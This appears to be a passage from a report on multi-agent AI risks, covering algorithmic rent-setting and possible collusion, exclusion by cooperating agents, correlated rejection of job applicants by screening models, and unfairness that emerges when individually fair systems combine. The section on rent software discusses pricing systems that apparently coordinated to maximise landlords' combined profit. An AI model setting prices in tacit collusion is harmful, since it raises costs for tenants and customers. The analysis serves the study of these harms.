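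An earlier ruling in the case shows how hard it is to decide what counts as collusion. US courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to fix prices as illegal in itself, but here the court chose to weigh the arrangement's effects. According to *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026), it did so because algorithmic pricing was new and the landlords had joined at different times, hadn't communicated directly, hadn't fully handed pricing over to the software and had no way to enforce an agreement.

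The case also fits the 2025 taxonomy less well than the petrol stations do. If one program recommends rents for thousands of buildings, there may be only one AI system, with the cooperation taking place among the landlords. The taxonomy's exclusion of single-system risks might then apply, even though a tenant's rent would be the same whether one program set it or fifty did. The next section discusses shared models as a cause of aligned behaviour.

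### Whether the software raised rents

Calder-Wang and Kim studied apartment buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. They distinguish two ways the software could change rents. It could help landlords respond faster to the market, or it could recommend the rents that would maximise the landlords' combined profit.

They found evidence of both. During the recession that began in 2008, buildings with the software charged lower rents than similar buildings without it and had fewer empty apartments. In the recovery, they charged more and had more empty apartments. Some tenants therefore gained from the software during the recession, and they may not have been the same people who paid more in the recovery.

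To test for coordination, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how renters in ten cities respond to price. When a typical building raises its rent by 1%, it loses about 3.3% of its demand, because tenants can move elsewhere. If all the apartment buildings in the data raised rents by 1% together, they would lose only about 1.3% of their demand. Landlords who maximise their combined profit will therefore charge more than landlords who compete. Among landlords using the same software, rents from 2009 to 2017 were more consistent with maximising combined profit than with competing, but there was no significant evidence of coordination between users of different software.

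Calder-Wang and Kim put the difference at about $25 a month per apartment in 2019. Across 4.2 million apartments, that comes to about $105 million a month, or $1.26 billion a year, although the paper gives the annual figure as $1.5 billion. They stress that they detected a pattern in prices, not an act of coordination, and that they do not judge whether it was legal.

The Council of Economic Advisers, which advised the Biden White House, had estimated a much larger cost. *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) puts the average at $70 a month in 2023, or 4% of rent, and the total at $3.8 billion. However, the council assumed that coordination was taking place. Its *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) also relies on demand estimates from a 2024 draft of Calder-Wang and Kim's study, which they have since revised. The lower figure seems safer, though it is for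 an earlier year.

Economists also disagree about the cause. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, point out that landlords who pool data may set different rents even if they still compete. In a model by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, as described by the trade publication PYMNTS, landlords have little to gain from coordinating when most apartments are full, because a building with no vacancies can't take a rival's tenants. Calder-Wang and Kim acknowledge that software could recommend high rents by mistake if it underestimates how readily tenants will leave.

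A tenant pays the same extra $25 under all these explanations, but only some of them involve collusion. The distinction helps in choosing a remedy, because a ban on sharing confidential data might end coordination but wouldn't correct a mistaken estimate of demand.

### Which tenants paid more

The estimates show more about where tenants paid extra than about who those tenants were. Calder-Wang and Kim found that the extra rent could reach $78 a month for districts at the 75th percentile, about three times the average. The Council of Economic Advisers found costs above $100 in six metropolitan areas. It had data only for whole metropolitan areas, and it warned that costs would vary between apartments in ways it couldn't observe.

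The burden could fall more heavily on either richer or poorer tenants. Calder-Wang and Kim found that renters with higher incomes are less sensitive to price, so software that maximises profit may set a larger markup for them. The software was also more common in large buildings, and the data cover only apartments let at market rates. The tenants who paid the most extra in dollars may therefore not have been the poorest.

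But if rent takes a larger share of poorer tenants' budgets, they can lose proportionally more, as household A did with petrol. An overcharge that is the same percentage for everyone in a building could also affect one racial group more than others, if that group is more likely to live in buildings that use the software. To find out, a researcher would have to link rents to the incomes and race of the tenants who paid them. Calder-Wang and Kim instead compare overcharges across years and districts.

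Calder-Wang and Kim cite a 2024 study by Raymond, which found that using algorithms to value homes helped close historical racial gaps in house values. Valuing a home is a different task from setting its rent, so the finding doesn't show that rent software is fair. But it is a reason to measure how algorithms affect racial gaps in housing rather than assume the effect.

The class action defined the victims by building, covering anyone who paid rent for an apartment in a property licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025. The fund comes to about $86 for each of 4.2 million apartments before fees, which is less than four months of the $25 monthly overcharge. Tenants must file a claim by 29 January 2027 to receive a share, according to Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld (2026), the law firms that represented them.

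Two groups of people could have been harmed without being in the class. The first is tenants whose landlords don't use the software. The Council of Economic Advisers explains that these landlords may raise their own rents when competitors become more expensive, but their tenants get nothing from the fund. The second is people who, like the 21 missing buyers in the simulated market, were priced out, and moved in with relatives because every apartment nearby cost too much. They get nothing from the fund either, and may be worse off than any tenant who paid the overcharge.

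### Cooperation that leaves people out

People can also lose from cooperation that is open and legal. Suppose ten cafés on a street use AI agents to order supplies. Eight of the agents pool their milk orders and get a discount, and the cafés announce this in their windows. The owners of the other two cafés, who recently moved to the country, weren't invited because nobody knew them. They pay full price and lose customers to their cheaper neighbours.

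*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe et al., 2020) distinguishes harm to people outside a cooperating group from cooperation that undermines useful competition, and calls the second "collusion". Greater cohesion within a country can cause the first kind of harm by putting its rivals at risk, even if the countries were never in a market together. The 2025 taxonomy made collusion a failure mode, but none of its 33 listed instances is exclusion, meaning harm to outsiders.

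The milk agreement isn't secret, so it isn't collusion in the ordinary sense. Whether it meets the taxonomy's broader definition depends on who decides whether cooperation is unwanted. The eight cafés want it, and so do their customers if coffee gets cheaper. The two excluded owners object, but they want to join the cooperation rather than stop it.

Collusion is therefore a poor category for this case. The usual remedy for collusion is to make agents compete again, but breaking up the milk agreement would raise costs for eight cafés. The two outsiders would get their customers back but still pay full price for milk. Letting them join the agreement on equal terms would help them more, and a larger order might even increase the discount.

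The difference between collusion and distributive harm is clearer outside markets. Suppose parents' AI assistants arrange shared lifts to school, and one child walks because her family has no assistant. If she used to get a lift from a neighbour who now drives somebody else's child, the arrangement has made her worse off. If she always walked, she has lost nothing, but she misses a benefit that the other children get. A distributive harm can include a missed benefit, whereas collusion in the ordinary sense requires somebody to lose. If one of the cars has an empty seat on her route, leaving her out is closer to conflict, provided the analyst counts her as a party.

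A defender of the taxonomy could treat any objectionable exclusion as unwanted cooperation. The category would then cover both cases, but only after someone had decided which exclusions are objectionable. It seems acceptable to leave a child out because the cars are full, but not because of her ethnicity. The agents cooperate in the same way whatever the reason, so the difference has to come from a principle of fairness.

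Dafoe and colleagues are more optimistic. They hypothesize that if many people get better at cooperating, the gains to those who cooperate will often outweigh the harm to outsiders "in aggregate", and they ask whether this might depend on how power is distributed. In the café example, if each of the eight gains $1,000 a year and each of the two loses $2,000, the net gain is $4,000.

The total would still be positive if the eight also pooled their electricity, deliveries and advertising on similar terms, and the same two cafés lost every time. Dafoe and colleagues' condition that the ability to cooperate be widely shared gives some protection, because those left out of one group could then form another. But two cafés can't get the discount that eight can, however capable their agents are. They would need a rule that any café on the street may join the group.

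## Correlated failure and the repeated rejection of the same people

The two excluded cafés lost every time because eight others had made an agreement. Job applicants can be rejected every time without any agreement between employers, if the employers' screening systems are similar enough. The 2025 taxonomy covers such similarity under network effects, in an entry called "homogeneity and correlated failures".

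Hammond and colleagues expect AI agents to be similar because the most advanced models are expensive to build. Few companies can afford to build them, so a small number of models may run many agents, which would then share the same faults, security weaknesses and biases. Training models on overlapping data or on the output of older models adds to the problem.

One danger is that many systems fail at once. According to Bommasani and colleagues, over 60% of the hundred largest US companies and eight of the ten largest federal agencies were using algorithms from a single vendor, HireVue, in May 2023. If HireVue's service went down for a month, hiring could stall at all of them, and every applicant would have to wait until the service came back.

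Outcome homogenization can occur even when every system is working normally. For example, an applicant might fail one employer's screen in March, another's in June and a third's in September.

Correlated failure and outcome homogenization are both correlations between systems. An engineer would look for the first by comparing what all the systems did on the same day, and for the second by comparing what they all decided about the same person. A labour market can look steady from one day to the next even if the same forty people fail every screen.

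### A ratio for repeated rejection

*Picking on the Same Person* proposes a way to measure the second problem:

homogenization = share of people whom every system rejects ÷ share expected if the systems decided independently

If the systems decide independently, the expected share of people rejected by all of them is the product of their rejection rates. Suppose 1,000 people apply to three employers, and each employer rejects half of them. The expected share is ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight, so 125 people get no interview. If all three employers use the same model, they reject the same 500 people. The ratio of actual to expected rejections by all three is then 500 ÷ 125 = 4.

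| How the employers decide | No interviews | One | Two | Three | Rejections in total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 125 | 375 | 375 | 125 | 1,500 | 1 |
| With one shared model | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 1,500 | 4 |
| With interviews spread as evenly as possible | 0 | 500 | 500 | 0 | 1,500 | 0 |

The division separates homogenization from strictness. Three very strict employers will all reject many of the same people even if the employers have nothing in common, and three accurate systems can still make all their mistakes about the same few people.

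But the ratio can mislead unless we also know how many people are affected. Suppose 1,000 people apply to the same three employers, and each employer rejects 90% of them. If the rejections are independent, 729 people get no interview, compared with 900 if the employers share a model. The ratio is only 1.23, although 171 more people get no interview under the shared model. When rejection is rare, the ratio can be very large even if few people are affected.

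A high ratio also doesn't prove a problem. Three unconnected law firms will all reject an applicant who hasn't passed the bar exam. If half the applicants haven't passed, the ratio is again 4, with no shared model and no unfairness. Independence is a useful baseline because it's simple, but nobody should expect sensible employers to meet it.

### From test data to language models

The same paper tested whether systems that share components fail the same people. In one experiment, the researchers used records of 1,000 German loans to train two models, one to predict whether a loan was a good risk and the other to predict whether it was for more than 2,000. When both models learned from the same records instead of separate samples, they were more likely to misjudge the same person. Their error rates barely changed, so an engineer checking only accuracy wouldn't have noticed the increase in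 shared errors.

Sharing a large base model had less consistent effects. In a test on photographs of celebrities, models trained from scratch were more homogeneous than models adapted from one shared base, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They suspect that the base model's broader training kept the adapted models from picking up the quirks of a small dataset. This result fits poorly with the taxonomy's explanation, which relies heavily on agents sharing an underlying model.

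In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) examined eleven datasets of faces, speech and text, each with the answers of three commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. On every dataset, all three systems failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On one dataset of facial expressions, the systems had error rates of 28%, 34% and 39%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on about 4% of the images, but they were all wrong on about 15%.

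The ratio can be high when errors are rare. In one of the speech datasets, all three systems misheard the same 0.2% of recordings, which was around 200 times the expected share but only about 60 recordings out of 30,000.

Improvements to individual systems did little for the cases that all three got wrong. When one system improved, 27% of the errors it could have corrected were on cases where both of the others had also failed, but only 10% of its actual improvements were on those cases. Amazon's system for judging whether a text is positive or negative corrected 303 answers on one dataset between 2020 and 2021, and at least one rival had already answered each of them correctly. A product can therefore become more accurate without helping the customers whom every product misunderstands.

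Toups and colleagues also compared models with dermatologists on images of skin disease. The dermatologists agreed with each other more than the models did, so homogeneity isn't unique to machines. But the models agreed more on darker skin than on lighter skin, whether they were right or wrong, while the dermatologists' agreement didn't vary with skin tone.

Language models have the same tendency. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In a second collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company, or of similar size or design, made more similar errors. Even after allowing for these factors, more accurate models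 had more errors in common. If that continues, employers who each buy a good screening system could end up with very similar ones.

Kim and colleagues then simulated a labour market with real résumés. Every firm advertised the same job and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If twenty firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm picked a language model at random to do the ranking, about 20% got none. If all twenty firms used one model with the same ranking, 75% would get none.

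Some of that 20% may have had unsuitable résumés, because the firms all wanted the same kind of person. Two firms could also pick the same model by chance. The simulation is still fair evidence that variety among today's suppliers can reduce the problem a good deal without removing it.

Other exams give similar results. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 tested models got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, often because one wrong option looked attractive. Exam questions have correct answers, but it's harder to say what counts as an error when a model judges a job applicant.

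### What the pymetrics records add

The pymetrics records cover real applications and track the same person across employers, which few earlier studies of hiring could do. But the 4% figure for people who applied to ten positions comes from a small group. Of 3.4 million applicants, 84% applied only once and 522 applied exactly ten times, so the 4% is about 21 people.

The evidence is much firmer for shorter searches. Nearly 36,000 people applied to four positions, and about 3,600 of them (10%) failed the screen all four times. The average position rejected 41.8% of its applications. If every position had rejected that share independently, about 3% of these people would have failed all four.

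Bommasani and colleagues use a more careful baseline that accounts for each position's rejection rate. If one applicant is rejected by firms X, Y and Z, they ask how often three randomly chosen applicants, one at each firm, would all have been rejected. For every number of applications they examined, applicants were rejected everywhere they applied more often than this baseline predicts.

The simplest explanation, that employers were using the same model, explains little of the result because very few people applied to two employers that shared one. Forty-two models served more than one company, and 142 pairs of employers had at least one model in common. An applicant to both employers in such a pair would get exactly the same score twice, probably while believing that she'd had two chances.

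Most of the repeated rejection must have come from different models judging the same game results in similar ways. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused the results, so someone who played badly because of a headache would have had those scores on every application for most of a year.

Bommasani and colleagues checked whether human hiring has the same pattern by reanalysing an experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,000 applications from invented people to 108 large US companies. Rejections in that experiment were close to independent. Of the invented people with four applications, 29% heard back from no company, compared with the 33% expected if rejections were independent. The researchers suggest that the extra rejections in the pymetrics data may be distinctive of centralised screening.

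This comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues wrote their résumés to be equally appealing, so employers had little reason to agree about who was best. Real applicants differ in ability, and separate employers might notice the same differences. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent measure of how good the applicants were, so they can't say how much of the repeated rejection was mistaken.

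To find out whether every model would reject the same person, the researchers asked pymetrics to run 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants, and got results for 939. Every applicant passed at least 52 models, but people don't apply for 495 jobs. When the researchers limited each person to positions that attracted similar applicants, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of failing every screen below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

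In the study, about 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one position with adverse impact against Black applicants, and 19% of Asian applicants applied to at least one with adverse impact against Asian applicants. If those positions had passed both groups at the rate of the most successful group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have succeeded. These figures don't establish whether either group was more likely to fail every screen, which the next section discusses.

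### Why accurate decisions might still add up to a wrong

Suppose Nadia applies to every employer in her industry, and each employer's model correctly predicts that she would do the job slightly less well than the people who get interviews. She may still have a complaint, though not against any particular employer.

The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman made this kind of complaint in a 2022 article, *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, and Creel has since developed it. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, set out her version and then criticize it. We can state her version in four premises, relying partly on *Picking on the Same Person*, which draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson.

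1. Work, education and credit are not like other goods. Without them, a person can't take part in society as an equal.
2. Losing every opportunity of this kind is far worse than losing one. Somebody who misses one job can still choose among the others.
3. When employers rely on the same ranking, it shuts some people out of every opportunity who would otherwise have had one.
4. A cheap and workable alternative would leave fewer people in that position, and wouldn't just put different people there.

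Creel concludes that the people shut out could reasonably reject the arrangement. She takes this test from T. M. Scanlon, who held that we should live by rules that nobody could reasonably reject.

The argument doesn't depend on whether the ranking is accurate. Each employer asked whether Nadia was one of the best applicants for its own job, and got the right answer. None of them asked whether a single ranking should decide who works in the whole industry, because none of them makes that decision. The argument also doesn't depend on Nadia's race or sex. Creel and Hellman think the exclusion is a problem even if the people excluded have nothing else in common, and they suggest making it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate hiring or lending across a sector.

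Jain and colleagues (2024) give a related reason in their defence of "algorithmic pluralism". In a passage that Hedden and Raghavan quote, they argue that people need a plurality of opportunities in order to be free and to shape their own lives. On this view, a shared screening system is a bottleneck that everyone must get through to reach many different jobs. Giving people ways around the test would therefore help, as would making the test fairer.

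The first two premises seem right, at least for people who need a job to live. Most of the dispute is about whether sharing a ranking shuts more people out, and what the downsides of stopping would be.

### Interviews, jobs and months without work

Hedden and Raghavan point out that changing how employers rank people doesn't create any jobs. If the three employers in the earlier example have 100 vacancies each and fill them all, 300 of the 1,000 applicants get work whether or not the employers share a model. Sharing a model does reduce the number of people who get an interview, from 875 if the employers decide independently to 500. But if any of the extra 375 people gets a job, that job would otherwise have gone to someone else.

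They accept that an interview can be worth having for the practice or encouragement, but doubt that it's worth much without a job at the end. This is a serious objection to using the homogenization ratio as a measure of unemployment, but it doesn't apply to goods that aren't scarce in the same way. A correct diagnosis for one patient doesn't use up another's, and a phone that recognizes one more accent still recognizes all the others. In cases like these, which Toups and colleagues studied, when fewer people are failed by every system, fewer people go without the good.

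If a tenth month without work hurts more than a first, as a fifth refusal may hurt more than a first, then the harm of unemployment depends on whether the same people keep missing out as well as on how many are out of work. Employers that share a ranking might turn down the same person whenever a job comes up.

Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm will respond to people gaining experience or qualifications. They also show that separate rankings can keep rejecting the same person even when the rankings change. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates Ann, Bob, Cat and another ranks them Cat, Bob, Ann. Each firm hires its top candidate, so Ann and Cat get jobs. If both rankings reverse the next year, the firms hire Ann and Cat again, and Bob still has no job.

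So variety doesn't guarantee that people take turns. But their reply assumes the algorithm gets new information. It didn't help an applicant that a better system would have detected her improvement, because pymetrics was still using her old game results.

Their answer on social groups is more convincing. Suppose 100 people apply for 90 jobs at different firms, and ten of the applicants belong to one ethnic group. If we know nothing about the rankings, the group is equally likely to end up with no jobs whether the firms share one ranking or each use their own. Ninety separate rankings are unlikely to put the same ten people last, but someone can also miss out by coming second on all ninety lists, if each firm has a different favourite. Sharing a ranking is more dangerous if every available ranking is extremely biased against some group, and safer if none is. Discrimination may also be easier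 to find in one ranking than in the combined effect of ninety.

### Whether consistent rejection can be deserved

Another defence of shared rankings is that some applicants are better than others. If Nadia is always slightly worse than the competition, perhaps she should always lose. The philosopher John Broome argues that when people have equal claims to something they can't divide, fairness requires giving them equal chances of getting it. He thinks people with slightly weaker claims should still get a smaller chance. Hedden and Raghavan find this far from obvious, and suggest that fairness may require giving the job to whoever has the strongest claim.

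Selecting purely on merit is easier to accept for one job than for many. Imagine two freelance translators who score 80 and 79 on an accurate test. Ten clients each offer one contract and use the test to choose, so the first translator gets all ten contracts and the second gets none. Merit may justify each client's choice, but a one-point lead doesn't obviously justify giving one translator all the work. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that need could count too, and after nine contracts the first translator probably needs the tenth less than the second does.

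The defence also depends on the rankings being right. When models make the same mistakes, five rejections may provide little more information than one. An applicant who fails five similar screens could easily conclude that five employers have separately found her unsuitable, and a sixth employer who heard about the rejections might conclude the same.

### What diversity costs in accuracy

In a theoretical model that Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan published in 2021, firms can hire better people by using different hiring models or adding some randomness, although employers might object that this means hiring worse ones. Two firms hire one person each, in random order, and the second firm chooses from whoever is left.

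A small example of our own shows why a second ranking helps. A program ranks three candidates and gets the order right in 8 cases out of 21. It swaps the top two in 4 cases, swaps the bottom two in 4, moves the best candidate to the bottom in 2, moves the weakest to the top in 2, and reverses the whole order in 1. The firms can either share one ranking or each get a separate ranking from an equally accurate program.

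| Who is left without a job | One shared ranking | Two separate rankings |
|---|---|---|
| The best candidate | 14.3% | 11.6% |
| The middle candidate | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| The weakest candidate | 57.1% | 59.9% |

If two firms share a ranking that wrongly puts the best candidate last, both miss her. The second firm may notice her if it uses its own ranking.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved the stronger result that, under certain assumptions, there is always a shared program, more accurate than the firms' own, that each firm will prefer whatever the other does. Yet the two firms together would hire better people if neither used it. Neither firm can fix this alone, because it would do worse by going back to its own program. This resembles the prisoner's dilemma, and Hammond and colleagues could reasonably call it a conflict, since both firms would do better on average with separate programs. But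 the employers are the ones who lose in this conflict, and Nadia's complaint would be the same if sharing a program made them better off.

Hedden and Raghavan, one of whom proved the original result, now think it is a limited argument against firms sharing a program. The loss in the model is modest, and the model assumes that firms' own programs make independent errors, which neither people nor algorithms do. Hedden and Raghavan also propose a way to keep the benefits of variety within a single system. In their simulations, 1,000 candidates applied to firms that could each estimate quality only roughly. Firms hired the best candidates when they all used the average of their estimates, slightly weaker ones when each used its own estimate, and the weakest when they all used a single estimate.

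The benefits of averaging may be hard to achieve in practice. In the Colombian law study, a majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting gives no way to identify which one. Voting differs from averaging scores, though both work best when errors cancel out.

Even if averaging works, it gives every firm the same ranking, so a candidate at the bottom of one list is at the bottom of them all. This arrangement hired the best people in the simulation. An employer who wanted variety for the sake of accuracy should be happy with it, but Nadia has no reason to be.

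Creel prefers that each firm add some randomness instead. In the example with 1,000 applicants, suppose the three employers share a model, but each employer gives only 450 of its 500 interviews to the highest scorers. Each draws the other 50 names at random from the remaining 550 applicants. About 413 people then get no interview from any employer, instead of 500. Applicants ranked 451st to 500th lose a guaranteed interview, though they may be barely distinguishable from those just below them. This drawback grows as employers draw more names at random, or if the scores are very accurate.

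Some departures from the ranking could even improve later selections enough to offset any initial loss. If a system always picks the candidates who look best, its users never learn whether it was wrong about the others. Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the most compelling objection to sharing a system. A system can instead raise the scores of candidates whose quality is more uncertain. They cite a study using data from a large US company in which this method chose a more demographically diverse set of candidates, because there was more uncertainty about applicants from minority backgrounds.

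### Whether different models solve both problems

To guard against correlated failures, Hammond and colleagues recommend diversifying agents and the models behind them, monitoring agents for correlated behaviour, introducing new technology and updates gradually, and studying what makes systems behave alike.

Gradual updates mainly help prevent simultaneous failure. If a vendor installs a faulty update at ten employers before sending it to the other ninety, most hiring continues while engineers fix the fault. But the delay doesn't help an applicant whom both the old and new versions reject.

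Monitoring could help with both problems, but only with the right data. An engineer can spot an outage from the systems' logs. To spot repeated rejection, a regulator would need to link the applications one person sends to different employers, and Bommasani and colleagues note that US agencies collect employment data in a form that makes this impossible. They suggest that regulators ask for the records of hiring vendors, which often hold many applications from the same person. Counting how many employers use each vendor is not enough, because one vendor's models can disagree and different vendors' models can reject the same people.

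Using different models is the remedy most likely to reduce both problems. It lowers the chance that one fault will stop every employer from hiring, and in the simulation by Kim and colleagues it cut the share of applicants without an interview from 75% to about 20%. But either problem can remain after the other is solved. A power cut could stop five employers with very different models if they all depend on the same data centre, and employers with separate data centres may have bought models that rank people in nearly the same order.

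In the pymetrics case, the information used to judge applicants needs to vary, not just the models. The models already differed between employers, but they all judged applicants by the same games. An employer could switch to another company's model and still reject the same people if that model used the same game results. To give them a second chance, the employer would have to consider something else, such as a work sample, or at least let them play the games again.

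## Fair systems that are unfair in combination

The employers who rejected Nadia could each defend their decision, but she was complaining about the combined effect of those decisions. Researchers call this a problem of composition, which is about whether systems that each have a property such as fairness still have it when they act on the same people. In their ethics chapter, under "compounding of unfairness and bias", Hammond and colleagues point out that most fairness research is about single systems, and that researchers understand little about how the guarantees for separate systems combine.

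Small amounts of unfairness that a regulator might tolerate in one system can add up across several. Suppose a tenant needs approval from a landlord, a company that lends the deposit and an insurer before moving into a flat. Each uses its own AI system, which approves 80% of men and 72% of women. The ratio of women's approval rate to men's is 0.9, which would satisfy the four-fifths rule used in hiring. If the three decisions are independent, about 51% of men get all three approvals but only 37% of women do, and the ratio falls to 0.73, which would fail the rule.

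Unfairness can also cancel out if the systems coordinate. If a tenant needs only two approvals, and one system favours men by this amount while the other favours women, about 58% of each sex get both. But each company's system would look unfair on its own, and women who needed approval only from the system that favours men would still do worse than men.

### Two lenders with equal approval rates

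A combination of systems can be unfair even if each system treats the groups equally. Suppose two lenders each approve half of the applicants from group A and half of those from group B, and everyone applies to both. The lenders' decisions about group A are independent, perhaps because each lender has its own records of these customers. Neither lender has many records of group B, so both buy the same credit score and always reach the same decision.

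| Per 100 applicants | No loan | One loan | Two loans | At least one loan | Approvals in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 25 | 50 | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Group B | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The share of a group that gets at least one loan is

share approved by lender 1 + share approved by lender 2 − share approved by both

Group fairness makes the first two terms equal for A and B. The last term is 25% for A and 50% for B, and neither lender can see it in its own records. Both lenders would pass an audit, although people in group B are twice as likely to end up with nothing. (The ratio for repeated rejection is 1 for group A and 2 for group B.)

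Which group is worse off depends on what people need. A car buyer needs only one loan, so group B does worse. But if a home buyer needs a mortgage from one lender and a deposit loan from the other, half of group B can buy a home and only a quarter of group A can. An auditor therefore has to decide which outcome matters before measuring anything.

Overlap sometimes differs between groups, as with the skin-disease models, which agreed more on darker skin. It is unclear whether it also differed in the pymetrics records. The adverse impact against Black and Asian applicants at some positions makes it more likely that they failed every screen, but checking this would also require comparing how much the screens overlapped for each group.

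### Why fair parts don't guarantee a fair whole

*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) proves several results about combinations like these. It mostly uses individual fairness, under which the difference between two people's chances of a good outcome can't exceed the distance between them on a similarity measure chosen for the task. If two people are equally qualified for a job, the distance is zero and their chances must be the same.

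Their main example is online advertising, where advertisers compete for one space on a page. Suppose Maya and Tess are equally qualified for a job, and the employer's system bids to show each of them its advert 80% of the time. A grocery company also bids, 75% of the time for Maya, who has small children, and 25% of the time for Tess. Each system is fair for its own purpose. But the grocery company pays more and wins whenever both bid, so their chances of seeing the job advert are:

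- Maya: (1 − 0.75) × 0.8 = 20%
- Tess: (1 − 0.25) × 0.8 = 60%

Maya sees the job advert a third as often as Tess, although the employer never considered her children.

Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two tasks with non-trivial measures of similarity, there are fair systems that become unfair when they compete, whatever rule picks the winner. The theorem doesn't imply that this happens with every pair of fair systems, but Dwork and Ilvento cite research by Lambrecht and Tucker on advertising that was meant to be gender-neutral but reached people unevenly, because advertisers competed more for the attention of some groups.

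They also propose a simple remedy, picking one advertiser at random and letting only that advertiser's system decide. If each advertiser has an equal chance of being picked, Maya and Tess both see the job advert 40% of the time, and neither company has to change its system. But the advertising space is empty more often. Tess would see no advert 47.5% of the time instead of 15%, so a platform funded by advertising has a reason to keep the unfair version.

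The lenders' case is closer to another of Dwork and Ilvento's examples, college admissions. The important outcome for a student may be getting into at least one college, and a place may be worth little without enough financial aid. Dwork and Ilvento find that fair decisions stay fair in certain cases when people need some combination of them, but that there is no general guarantee of this.

The order of decisions can also make a fair system unfair. Suppose a company interviews candidates one at a time, accepts each with a 50% probability and stops when it accepts someone. The first candidate has a 50% chance of getting the job, the second 25% and the third 12.5%. People with friends at the company tend to hear about jobs early and so get the first interviews. Interviewing candidates in a random order would help. If candidates arrive over time, the company can solve the problem only if it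 knows in advance how many there will be.

Group fairness has the same problems and can hide some of them. An employer that checks its decisions by race and by gender may not notice that it treats parents of a particular race and gender badly. The law may even forbid the employer to ask who has children, while the grocery company in the earlier example can legitimately consider this.

Components that look unfair can also combine into a fair system, so an auditor who tests only the components can't tell whether the whole system is fair.

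### Three things called bias

The systems in these proofs don't exchange information. Language-model agents often work in teams and read each other's answers, so one agent's prejudice could spread to the others, or the others could correct it. Researchers have begun to test this, but they use "bias" to mean at least three things. Suppose a team of agents repeatedly has to choose which of three patients a hospital should treat first.

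- A gap between social groups: over many cases, the team chooses women less often than men with the same needs.
- A skewed distribution of answers: the team gives one patient 80% of its support and the others 10% each.
- A drift of opinion: the agents start out evenly divided and move towards one patient as they talk.

A team can have one of these without the others. If the team strongly supports a woman in half of the cases and a man in the other half, its answers are skewed without a gap between the sexes. If the agents drift towards the patient in most danger, the drift is an improvement. The "collective bias" that Ashery and colleagues found was a skewed choice between letters and disadvantaged nobody.

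Drift can lead agents to converge on a biased outcome even when their instructions are to argue for the opposite. *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Coppolillo, Manco and Aiello in which this happened.

### Discussion and the gap between men and women

Madigan and colleagues, most of whom work at a research lab owned by Visa, ran experiments to measure gaps between men and women. They formed teams of three different models from a pool of ten that included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Twelve teams predicted whether each of 488 people earned more than $50,000 a year, and eight predicted whether each of 763 bank customers was a high credit risk. The agents discussed each case until all three agreed or five rounds had passed. In one format they responded to each other from the start,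 and in the other each agent first drafted an answer alone.

Three of the teams that predicted income had very different gaps in accuracy between men and women. A figure of 0.109 means a gap of about 11 percentage points.

| Team | Each model alone | Open discussion | Separate drafts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 0.109, 0.108, 0.115 | 0.133 | 0.136 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 0.095, 0.108, 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.077 |
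| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.109, 0.158, 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.099 |

The team with Mistral Nemo had a larger gap than any of its members, and the team with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a smaller one. Testing the models separately would not have revealed this. But the differences are small. If a third of the 488 people were women, a change in three or four decisions about them would be enough to explain why the team with Mistral Nemo did worse than its worst member.

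Across all the teams, discussion usually reduced the accuracy gap. The median change was a fall of 3% on the income data and 8% on the credit data. Madigan and colleagues call the typical improvement modest, but the median gap in recall fell by 80% on both datasets. Recall is the share of people in a category, such as high earners, whom the team correctly identifies. The gap in precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, rose by 6% on the income data and 10% on the credit data.

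The worst results were much worse than the median. At the 99th percentile, the accuracy gap more than doubled on both datasets, and the precision gap on the income data grew about tenfold. These figures are less alarming than they sound because the researchers compared each team with each of its members in turn. The average gap of the three models in the team with Grok 4 was 0.116, so a team that matched the average would count as 45% more biased than Claude alone. A tenfold increase may also start from a very small gap. Still, a bank that had tested only its fairest model would underestimate how biased the team could be.

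The measures also record only the size of a gap, not its direction. A team could switch from being less accurate about women to being less accurate about men, and its score would stay the same. Lower accuracy does not always hurt the people concerned either, since some of the errors may be approvals of loans that the bank should have refused.

### Chains of agents and skewed answers

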